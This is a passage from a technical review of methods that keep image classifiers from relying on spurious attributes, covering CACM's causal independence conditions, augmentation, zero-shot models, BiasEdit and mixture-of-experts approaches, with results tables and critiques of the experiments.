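Penalties on the representation need a more specific target than "ignore colour". Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, derive the target from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The graph implies that the core features are independent of the attribute, either overall or among images with the same label, and training enforces the same independence on the representation. Kaur and colleagues extended this approach to several attributes and to attributes with more than two values. They distinguish four relations between an attribute and the label:

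- **Independent:** the attribute has no connection with the label. They put the hospital in Camelyon17 in this category.
- **Causal:** the label influences the attribute, as in Waterbirds, where the designers chose each background according to the type of bird.
- **Confounded:** something else influences both, as they argue for region and land use in the FMoW satellite images.
- **Selected:** whether an image enters the dataset depends on both, for instance if a collector keeps mainly the images whose colour and label match.

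Each relation implies different conditions on the core features:

| Relation | Independent of the attribute overall | Independent of the attribute within each label |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | No | Yes |
| Confounded | Yes | No |
| Selected | No | Yes |

Rotation and colour in Col+Rot-MNIST illustrate the first two rows. The mixture of shapes is the same at every angle, so shape is independent of rotation. Colour is correlated with shape because colour follows the label, which depends on shape. In training, shape and colour indicate the same label in 67.5% of images, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. A method that required overall independence from colour would therefore penalise a network for recognising shapes. Among images with the same label, however, shape and colour are independent. For example, 85% of images labelled "high" are red, whether the digit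 itself is high or low.

Independence within each label works for both rotation and colour, so it takes the confounded case to rule out a single condition that works for every attribute. Suppose two clerks each label half of the digits, one stamping them red and the other green. The red clerk labels all the high digits correctly but also labels half of the low ones "high". The green clerk labels all the low digits correctly but also labels half of the high ones "low". If half of each clerk's digits are high, 75% of the red images and 25% of the green ones end up labelled "high".

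Shape is independent of colour here, because both clerks receive the same mixture of digits. But among the images labelled "high", all the green ones show high digits and only two thirds of the red ones do. Requiring independence from colour within each label would therefore penalise a model for recognising shape correctly.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that no single independence condition holds for all four relations. They also prove that a classifier must satisfy every condition that the core features satisfy, or its loss will change under some shift in the attributes. Any method that always enforces the same condition must therefore fail on some dataset, even with a single attribute. In their experiments on artificial data, enforcing independence within each label worked better for causal and selected attributes, while enforcing overall independence did so for confounded ones.

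The theorem assumes that the core features cause the label, as they do in Colored MNIST, whose designers computed each label from the digit. If the label causes the core features, as when a bird's species determines its plumage, the confounded row changes. An appendix to the same paper shows that a single condition, independence within each label, is then valid for all four relations. In many image tasks, the label arguably does cause the core features. The data may not reveal which causal direction holds, since the two are indistinguishable in the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues use.

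### Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization

Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), the method that Kaur and colleagues propose, chooses a condition for each attribute and then penalises violations.

In the first phase, the user states how each attribute relates to the label, and CACM looks up the matching condition. If the data don't fit the four relations, the user supplies a causal graph, and CACM finds the conditions by d-separation, a standard rule for working out from a graph which variables are independent once others are held fixed.

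The second phase adds a penalty for each attribute to the ordinary loss:

average loss + Σ_A λ_A · penalty_A

where λ_A sets the strength of the penalty for attribute A. The penalties use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. For samples u and v, it is

MMD² = mean k(u, u′) + mean k(v, v′) − 2 · mean k(u, v), with k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

The function k measures how similar two values are, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the two samples come from the same distribution, values are about as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero.

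On the combined digits, the rotation penalty compares the network's outputs at 15° with those at 60°. The colour penalty compares outputs for red and green digits that share a label and angle, which gives four comparisons. A network that used only colour would give very different outputs for red and green digits labelled "high", so its colour penalty would be large. A network that used only shape would incur almost none of this penalty.

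Comparing colours within each angle also closes the loophole that Col+Rot-MNIST leaves for IRM, because it penalises any reliance on colour at either training angle.

CACM is also less affected than group DRO by the shrinking groups. It treats each attribute separately, so with three attributes and 8,000 images, each comparison for a causal attribute can still use about 200 images per class in which that attribute does not match the label. Comparisons within a training batch use far fewer images. Kaur and colleagues used 64 digits per environment in each batch, so only about three of the digits labelled "high" at 15° would be green.

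Treating attributes separately can also miss shortcuts that combine them. If colour and angle predict the label only jointly, as in the earlier example of red upright and green tilted digits, the outputs of a network that relied on both would be independent of each attribute alone, so neither penalty would detect the shortcut.

### Results

The table compares CACM with the highest-scoring of the 15 baselines, which is not always the same method. Model selection for the baselines used data from the test distribution.

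| Dataset | Shift | CACM | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Colour | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| Digits | Rotation | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| Digits | Both | 54.1% | 49.3% |
| Small NORB | Lighting | 85.4% | 66.7% |
| Small NORB | Azimuth | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| Small NORB | Both | 69.6% | 64.2% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | Background | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | Background and weather | 70.5% | 64.7% |

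On images of digits and toys, CACM has a large advantage when only the correlated attribute shifts, none when only the independent attribute shifts, and about five points when both shift. Its 20-point lead on colour is partly due to weak baselines. IRM did better in other papers, where it reached 65% to 67% on Colored MNIST.

CACM scores 54.1% on the combined digit task, only about four points above chance and about eight points below its score for rotation alone. Measured from the 75% ceiling, it loses 4.6 points to colour, 12.6 to rotation and 20.9 to both, so the combined loss exceeds the 17.2-point sum of the separate losses. If CACM followed colour as rarely as it does on the colour-only task, in about 7% of decisions, the mixture formula would predict a combined score of 58.7%. To score 54.1%, it would have to follow colour in about 16% of decisions.

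One possible reason is that training applies the colour penalty only to digits at 15° and 60°, so nothing prevents the network from responding to colour at 90°. The classifier in the non-linear theorem similarly ignores spurious features only near its training environments. The gap could also come from differences between the training sets, since the rotation-only digits are greyscale. Testing the trained network on 90° digits in both colours would help decide between these explanations.

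### Does the right condition matter?

Kaur and colleagues tested this on small NORB with the lighting shift alone, by enforcing several versions of the condition:

| Independence from lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and environment | 85.4% |

The last condition is the correct one. Comparing within environments matters on small NORB because its environments contain different toys, so the core features differ between them. On the coloured digits, where every environment draws on the same kinds of digit, comparing within environments made almost no difference (69.7% without it and 70.4% with it). This agreement with the theory is better evidence for the causal argument than CACM's lead over the baselines.

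However, even the least suitable condition beat ERM by seven points, so over a third of the improvement came from using the lighting labels at all. Wrong conditions also became more harmful as the penalty grew. With overall independence within each environment, accuracy fell below 40% at high penalty strengths, while with the correct condition accuracy stayed steady.

The test with two shifts is less conclusive. Swapping the roles of lighting and azimuth lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 points over three seeds, so the difference is only about two standard errors. The swapped version still scored slightly higher than the best baseline.

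### Unequal information

In the digit and toy experiments, the baselines received the images and their environments, while CACM also received the colour or lighting of each training image. On the tasks with rotation or azimuth alone, all methods had the same information and CACM had no advantage. The comparison therefore can't show how much of its lead on the other tasks comes from the causal conditions and how much from the extra labels.

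As a partial control, Kaur and colleagues gave the baselines the attribute values by using them to define environments. On an artificial dataset with one causal attribute, some methods improved and others got worse, and the best reached 75.0%, compared with 89.3% for CACM. On Waterbirds with weather, eight of the 15 baselines improved and seven got worse. The best score was 57.7%, below the 64.7% that Mixup reached with the original environments.

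This control doesn't cover the digits or the toys, and attribute values may not be sensible environments for methods designed for other kinds of environment. A stronger control on the digits would be ERM on data reweighted so that both colours are equally common within each label. This would use the same colour labels as CACM and remove colour's predictive value without a causal penalty.

On the original Waterbirds, all the methods had the same information, and CACM scored 84.5%, six points ahead of the next best. But the group DRO baseline scored 70.4%, 21 points less than Sagawa and colleagues had reported, and their result is also higher than CACM's. Tuning is a likely cause of the gap between the two group DRO scores. Kaur and colleagues searched weight penalties up to 0.01, while Sagawa and colleagues used 1.0 in their strong-penalty experiments. The two studies used different optimisers,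 so these values are hard to compare directly.

The appendix table for the Waterbirds control lists CACM's score with both shifts as 84.5% ± 0.6, but the main table lists it as 70.5% ± 1.1. The larger figure matches the score for the background shift alone, so it is probably a copying error. If 70.5% is correct, CACM leads the best baseline by 13 points instead of 27.

### What the user has to know

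The conditions that CACM enforces are necessary but not sufficient for stable performance. A network that gives the same output for every image satisfies all of them. Kaur and colleagues also point out that the method can't remove the influence of a spurious attribute that nobody recorded.

Penalties also differ in how strictly they enforce their conditions. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022), which covers tasks where the label causes the core features, penalises a simple average that is zero whenever two variables are conditionally independent. This average is easy to compute, but it can also be zero when the variables are dependent, for example when one is symmetric around zero and the other is its square.

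The user must also classify each attribute correctly. A statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label, but data alone can distinguish causal, confounded and selected attributes only in special cases. One such case is when every attribute is recorded, all the correlated attributes have the same relation to the label, and the core features have the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise the user has to work out each attribute's type from how the data was produced. This is easy for Waterbirds, whose designers documented the procedure, and harder for satellite images.

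There appears to be no published independent replication of CACM's scores on the combined shifts, and no published reply to the theorem.

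## Methods that work without attribute labels

Group DRO and CACM need a record of the spurious attributes in every training image, and many image collections have none. Without such records, a method needs another way to distinguish spurious attributes from the intended ones. For example, if every low digit in a training set is red and every high digit is green, a colour classifier fits the data as well as a shape classifier, and nothing in the images or labels shows which one the developers wanted. Li and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that no method can mitigate shortcuts without some assumptions about them.

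Methods that do not use attribute labels can get the missing information from a developer's choice of image transformations, a model's earlier training on other data, the names of the classes, or an assumption about which cues a network learns first. Such a method may therefore still require someone to know what the shortcuts are.

### How augmentation weakens a shortcut

Data augmentation alters training images but keeps their labels. If the alteration randomises a spurious attribute, that attribute becomes a worse predictor. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 85% of training images and shape in 75%. If a developer gave a random colour to a share q of the images, colour would agree with the label in

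0.85 · (1 − q) + 0.5 · q = 0.85 − 0.35q

The accuracy of predicting from colour falls below the 75% achieved by shape once q, the probability of giving an image a random colour, exceeds about 0.29. The most accurate rule on the training data would then follow shape, even though about 70% of the images were not recoloured. This augmentation needs no colour labels, but the developer has to know that colour is irrelevant to the task. If the task were to name the ink colour, recolouring the images would make some of the labels wrong.

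The calculation assumes that a network can't distinguish the images the developer recoloured from the others. If the new colours looked unnatural, the network could ignore colour in those images and keep using it in the others, where it would still predict the correct label 85% of the time.

Augmentation also does nothing about a cue that it leaves intact. Rotating a photograph or changing its contrast does not hide a forest road, remove a smile or lengthen a sleeve. Some alterations may make another cue more prominent. To reduce reliance on texture in ImageNet, Li and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the texture of another picture. The watermarks on the carton images remained visible or stood out more, which could explain why models came to rely on them more.

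### Augmentation and pre-training in a large comparison

Jeon and colleagues included four general-purpose augmentations in their comparison of shift types, none of which requires knowledge of the attributes that shift. RandAugment applies operations chosen at random from a fixed list, such as rotation. AutoAugment applies combinations of operations that an automated search found useful. AugMix blends several altered copies of an image. The fourth is the cropping and flipping normally used in ImageNet training.

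They trained each method both from random weights and from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives each method's average accuracy over all types of shift on the five controlled datasets, and its average over the three real-world datasets. All methods below the first three rows use a ResNet-18. L2D learns its own augmentations. Partition-and-Debias is described below.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pre-trained |
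|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| Vision transformer | 49.6% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 70.9% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| L2D | 66.4% | 82.6% | 52.7% | 68.2% |
| Partition-and-Debias | 68.2% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
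| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

On the controlled datasets, pre-training raised the accuracy of a plain ResNet-18 by 19 points, while RandAugment, the best method when training from scratch, raised it by 9. Of the 12 specialised methods that Jeon and colleagues tested, six beat the plain ResNet-18 when trained from scratch. With pre-training, only three did, by at most 1.1 points.

Much of this benefit may have little to do with spurious attributes. The controlled training sets are small (about 225 images for CelebA), so anything that helps a network learn from few examples should raise its score. The augmentations also improved the ResNet-18 when there was no shift. A general improvement would fit another finding by Jeon and colleagues that a method that helps with one type of shift tends to help with the others, even those it was not designed for.

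According to the paper's abstract, these augmentations perform best overall on both synthetic and real-world datasets. On the real-world datasets, this depends on pre-training. With pre-training, the four augmentations averaged 68.3%, more than any other group of trained methods, although the vision transformer reached 70.9% without these augmentations. When trained from scratch, all four scored 1.8 to 5.1 points below the plain ResNet-18. The reported uncertainties are about two points per score, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

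Pre-training can also teach a model a shortcut if the pre-training data contain the same correlation. The accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, rose by 12 to 16 percentage points on carton images when Li and colleagues added the watermark. They found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP.

The way developers adapt a pre-trained model also affects how well it generalises. Li and colleagues tested a vision transformer pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. With only a new last layer trained on ImageNet, it lost 10.4 points when backgrounds no longer matched the objects. With all its layers fine-tuned, it lost 4.4 points. The same architecture trained on ImageNet alone lost 5.4 points.

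### Zero-shot models

A vision-language model can classify images without training on the dataset in question. CLIP compares an image with a text description of each class, while other models answer a written question about the image. The user supplies only the class names and a prompt. Jeon and colleagues tested seven such models: two sizes of CLIP, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5-vision, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. CLIP dates from 2021 and the newest of the others from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the multimodal models of 2026.

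The seven averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on the real-world ones. The second figure combines very different tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Average of the seven models (calculated) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species | 19.9% | 51.8% |
| FMoW | Building or land use | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour | 58.4% | 58.1% |

The tumour task has two classes, so 58.4% is close to chance. FMoW has 62 categories, so 18.2% is far above chance, but it is still poor.

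Zero-shot models never see the experiment's training images, so their accuracy is the same whichever attributes shift in those images. Their constant score across single and combined shifts is therefore not evidence that they cope well with combinations, but it does make them a useful baseline. When the training data contained a spurious correlation, most of the trained methods did worse than the zero-shot models, even with pre-training. When some attribute values were rare or unseen but there was no spurious correlation, most pre-trained methods did better than they did.

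Prompt selection also raises the zero-shot averages. For the models that answer questions, Jeon and colleagues tried three prompts per dataset and reported the best result, which amounts to choosing the prompt with test data. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 88.2% on the controlled datasets with the best prompt for each, but 72.1% with the first general prompt for all of them. On dSprites, its accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 86.4% across prompts.

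The newer GPT-4o did not always outperform LLaVA-1.5. On DeepFashion, a two-class task, GPT-4o scored between 50% and 51.3%, while LLaVA-1.5 reached 91.3%. GPT-4o probably gave nearly every image the same answer, perhaps because it applied the class names differently than the dataset's designers intended.

### Last Layer Ensemble

If developers know which shortcuts to expect, they can design an augmentation for each. Combining the augmentations is harder, because one may strengthen a cue that another should weaken, as style transfer seems to do with watermarks. Last Layer Ensemble, the method that Li and colleagues propose, keeps the augmentations apart. It works as follows for K known shortcuts:

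1. The developer chooses K augmentations, each of which alters one shortcut.
2. A shared network converts every image into features.
3. K + 1 classifiers use those features. One trains on the original images, and each of the others trains on images with one type of augmentation.
4. A further classifier, the shift detector, learns to recognise which augmentation an image has undergone.
5. For a test image, the detector's probabilities determine how much weight each classifier's output receives.

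The developer needs to know how many shortcuts there are and what kind, but not which training images contain them. On UrbanCars, however, Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training. That requires background and object labels for the validation images, so the published scores depend on some attribute labels.

For UrbanCars, the augmentations swapped backgrounds and objects between the two classes. The accuracies below follow from the published gaps:

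| Misleading attribute | ERM (calculated) | Last Layer Ensemble (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Background | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Object | 86.4% | 94.0% |
| Both | 28.4% | 90.8% |

Last Layer Ensemble removes most of the accuracy loss from each misleading attribute and almost all of the interaction between them. A misleading background lowers accuracy by 2.4 points and a misleading object by 3.0. The additive rule predicts 91.6% when both mislead, which differs from the observed score by about one test image. DI, trained with labels for both attributes, scored 89.4% in the last row, but its in-distribution accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 96.7% for the ensemble.

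This is a favourable test, because the augmentations alter exactly the two attributes that the designers of UrbanCars made spurious. They would leave a third shortcut in all the training images if the developer had not listed it.

On ImageNet, where they trained only the last layers, Li and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | Accuracy lost to watermarks | Accuracy gained on cartons with watermarks | Accuracy lost to changed textures | Accuracy lost to changed backgrounds |
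|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| One last layer, all augmentations | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| Ensemble without shift detector | 17.8 | 36 | 66.5 | 4.8 |
| Full method | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

The single last layer reduces the loss from watermarks almost as much as the full method, so most of that improvement comes from the augmentation. Separate classifiers help more with texture and background, but they depend on the detector because a plain average gives equal weight to classifiers that were never trained on watermarked versions of other classes. Even the full method loses 61 points when textures change, so retraining the last layer only partly compensates for the features underneath.

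### Finding the attributes with BiasEdit

Last Layer Ensemble depends on a list of shortcuts. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts and then edits the training images.

BiasEdit first uses a vision-language model to list keywords for each image, such as "woman", "hair" or "dress". For each class, it excludes the class name and keeps the keywords that make the class more probable, so that P(class | keyword) > P(class). It then selects the keyword with the highest mutual information with the class, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the class. The mutual information criterion screens out rare words. On a set of face photographs labelled young or old, the probability criterion alone selected "snacks" and "brazil", while the two criteria together selected "woman" for young and "man" for old.

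An image-editing model then makes two new versions of every image. One changes the spurious attribute, for example turning a young woman into a young man. The other changes the class, making the same woman old. The classifier is trained as usual on both the original and edited images.

The method needs no attribute labels but uses the meaning of the class names, so it can work even when every training image has the usual attribute for its class. With face photographs like this, the words "young" and "old" are needed to tell whether the task is to recognise age or gender, because the images and labels fit both. After training on such photographs, accuracy on unusual combinations was 62.5%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary training.

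Perfect edits would overcorrect here. Each original image would have two edited versions with the opposite pairing, so the attribute would match its usual class in only a third of the final training set. The trained network still scored 98.9% on usual combinations and 62.5% on unusual ones. Either the edits often fail to remove the original cue, or the network learns to treat edited images differently.

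Seo and colleagues tested BiasEdit with two shortcuts on a version of CelebA where the label is whether a person is smiling. In the training data, smiling people are mostly female and young, and non-smiling people are mostly male and older. The keyword search ranked both attributes at the top for each class.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.6% | 46.9% |
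| SoftCon | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| LfF | 62.2% | 51.1% |
| DFA | 79.6% | 53.8% |
| BiasEdit | 96.5% | 63.4% |
| Coin flips (calculated) | 50% | 50% |

SoftCon is a contrastive method, which trains a network on how similar images should be. DFA swaps features between images. BiasEdit is the only method that scores more than four points above chance on the worst group. It loses almost no accuracy on ordinary images, but it misclassifies more than a third of the worst group.

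The result includes no estimate of variation between runs and no separate scores for gender and age, so it doesn't show how the two losses combine or whether BiasEdit reduced reliance on both attributes. The standard procedure selects one keyword per class, but this test used the top two. On data with an unknown number of shortcuts, someone would have to decide how many keywords to edit.

Images from the web gave a smaller improvement. In a test of telling doctors from nurses, accuracy on the less common gender for each job rose from 44.0% to 53.1%, while accuracy on the more common one fell from 92.4% to 88.3%.

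### Partition-and-Debias

Partition-and-Debias, which Jiaxuan Li, Duc Minh Vo and Hideki Nakayama published in 2023, uses a mixture of experts, a network that combines the outputs of several sub-networks. It assigns different biases to different experts and requires neither a list of shortcuts nor an editing model.

According to Jeon and colleagues, it detects spurious correlations with generalised cross-entropy, a loss of the form

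(1 − pᵠ) / φ

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and φ is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual logarithmic loss, this multiplies each image's influence on training by pᵠ. With φ = 0.7, an image that the network already classifies correctly with 90% confidence keeps 93% of its influence, while one at 10% keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on images that fit what it has already learned. If it learned a shortcut first, the images it continues to get wrong are likely to be those that contradict the shortcut.

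The user does not need to know any attributes, but the approach assumes that spurious cues are easier to learn than core features. When there are several shortcuts, the order in which the network learns them also matters. On UrbanCars, the network learned the background before the co-occurring object, so a method that uses a single snapshot of training can miss one of them. Using separate experts is a plausible way to address this.

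In Jeon and colleagues' comparison, Partition-and-Debias was the best of the 12 specialised methods on the controlled datasets when trained from scratch, scoring almost six points above a plain ResNet-18. With pre-training, it scored almost four points below ResNet-18 on those datasets. On the real-world datasets, it scored below ResNet-18 both with and without pre-training. One possible reason for the drop with pre-training is that a pre-trained network recognises core features so quickly that ease of learning no longer distinguishes shortcuts from them, but nobody has tested this explanation on these results.

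The comparison also leaves out pairs of spurious correlations, which the experts are meant to handle, so the scores don't measure how well the method separates several shortcuts.

### Experts for different environments

Nguyen and colleagues' method, MESSI, also uses a mixture of experts. It needs a label for the environment each training image came from, but not for the image's attributes.

Many domain generalisation methods make a network's features for each class similar across all environments. With K environments there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs to align, so three environments give 3 pairs and 17 give 136. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the penalty is a sum over pairs, adding environments can only lower the best value of the training objective, because every new pair adds a non-negative term to the penalty. The representation may then lose features that are useful in only some environments.

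MESSI instead has a router that decides how much each of six experts contributes to an image's features. An expert aligns two environments more strongly if the router sends it many images of the same class from both. The alignment weight for environments i and j is

a = σ(αρᵢ) · σ(αρⱼ)

where ρ is the expert's average share of that class in an environment, α is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Nguyen and colleagues describe this as aligning only selected environments, but the formula never switches alignment off. An expert that receives no images from either environment still has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With α = 4, the value they used for wildlife photographs, the maximum is about 0.96.

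The experiment on coloured and rotated digits compares MESSI only with CORAL, which aligns the means and covariances of features across environments. The two CORAL columns give results for the weakest and strongest penalties in the experiment.

| Training environments | CORAL, weak penalty | CORAL, strong penalty | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
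| 7 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 74.0% |
| 9 | 72.0% | 64.9% | 75.3% |
| 11 | 70.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |
| 13 | 71.0% | 66.2% | 74.1% |
| 15 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 75.0% |
| 17 | 69.4% | 59.8% | 73.5% |

With few environments, the networks probably predicted the same class for every image. Eight of the published averages for three and five environments are exactly 50.79%, across MESSI and several strengths of CORAL. Networks that used colour or shape, even badly, would be unlikely to have identical averages.

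With seven or more environments, MESSI's accuracy is close to the ceiling of about 75% set by the label noise. Its accuracy with 17 environments is 73.5%, which means that it correctly classifies about 97% of digits as low or high after correcting for that noise. The corresponding figures for weak and strong CORAL are 89% and 70%.

The decline after the peak is 2.6 points with the weak penalty and 7.9 with the strong one, which supports the view that alignment causes part of it. But the total number of images is fixed, so each environment also contributes fewer images as the number of environments grows. Including ERM, which has no alignment penalty, would have shown how much of the decline remains without one. Because colour is unrelated to the label in the test set, the experiment doesn't show whether MESSI would stay above chance if the relationship between colour and label were reversed.

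On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a mixture of experts without any alignment scored 89.1%, and aligning all environments lowered this to 87.1%. MESSI's selective alignment scored 89.0% without the two penalties that keep routing decisive and balanced, and 90.9% with them. Selective alignment therefore avoided the harm from aligning everything, but it improved on no alignment only with the routing penalties. The full method took about 12 times as long to train as ERM with a ResNet-50.

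### A method that needs labels for several biases

*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) returns to attribute labels but uses them differently from group DRO. Its method, Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation, needs a label for each known spurious attribute during training, but not when the trained model classifies an image.

In the first stage, a separate encoder learns to predict each attribute. The method adds the encoders' features bⱼ to the image's main features h, giving more weight to those that resemble h most:

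h′ = h + Σⱼ αⱼbⱼ

The classifier trains on h′. Because the encoders already supply the spurious information, the main network gains less from learning it, though it still can.

The second stage removes the encoders' features from the classifier's input and trains on h alone. It takes the part of each bⱼ that is perpendicular to h, called lⱼ, and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss L:

0.01 · Σⱼ (∇ₕL · lⱼ)²

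The penalty is large if moving h slightly in a spurious direction would change the loss. A small penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, though Dwivedi and colleagues describe the result as provable invariance. The gradient of the loss also shrinks as the margin grows, as in gradient starvation. At a margin of 3, the squared penalty is about 110 times smaller than at a margin of 0, even if the classifier relies on the spurious direction just as much. The images that fit a shortcut often have the largest margins, so the penalty has the least effect on them.

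Dwivedi and colleagues tested their method on three datasets. The first contains digits with spurious foreground and background colours. In the other two, CelebA and COCO, the label is gender. The spurious attributes in CelebA are lipstick and heavy make-up. In COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they are two categories of objects, one for sports and the outdoors and the other for kitchens and other indoor settings. The largest reported improvement in worst-group accuracy is 8%.

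The text and the table of settings report different training schedules, and anyone repeating the work would need to resolve this first. The text gives 80 epochs for the first stage on digits and 20 on the other datasets, with 10 for the second stage on all of them, but the table gives 6 and 3.

### Independent tests

The general benefit of pre-training and augmentation has the broadest support. Wiles and colleagues found in a large comparison that both improve accuracy under many kinds of shift, although the best method varied between datasets. Jeon and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion for combined shifts. The two studies used different experiments, so their agreement supports the general finding but does not confirm particular scores.

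Jeon and colleagues independently tested Partition-and-Debias in their comparison, with mixed results, but their test did not include the several simultaneous shortcuts the method was designed for. The scores given here for Last Layer Ensemble, BiasEdit, MESSI and Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation come from the groups that developed them. These scores can't be used to rank the four methods, because no two were tested on the same task. Two of the experiments use CelebA, but gender is a spurious attribute in one and the label in the other.
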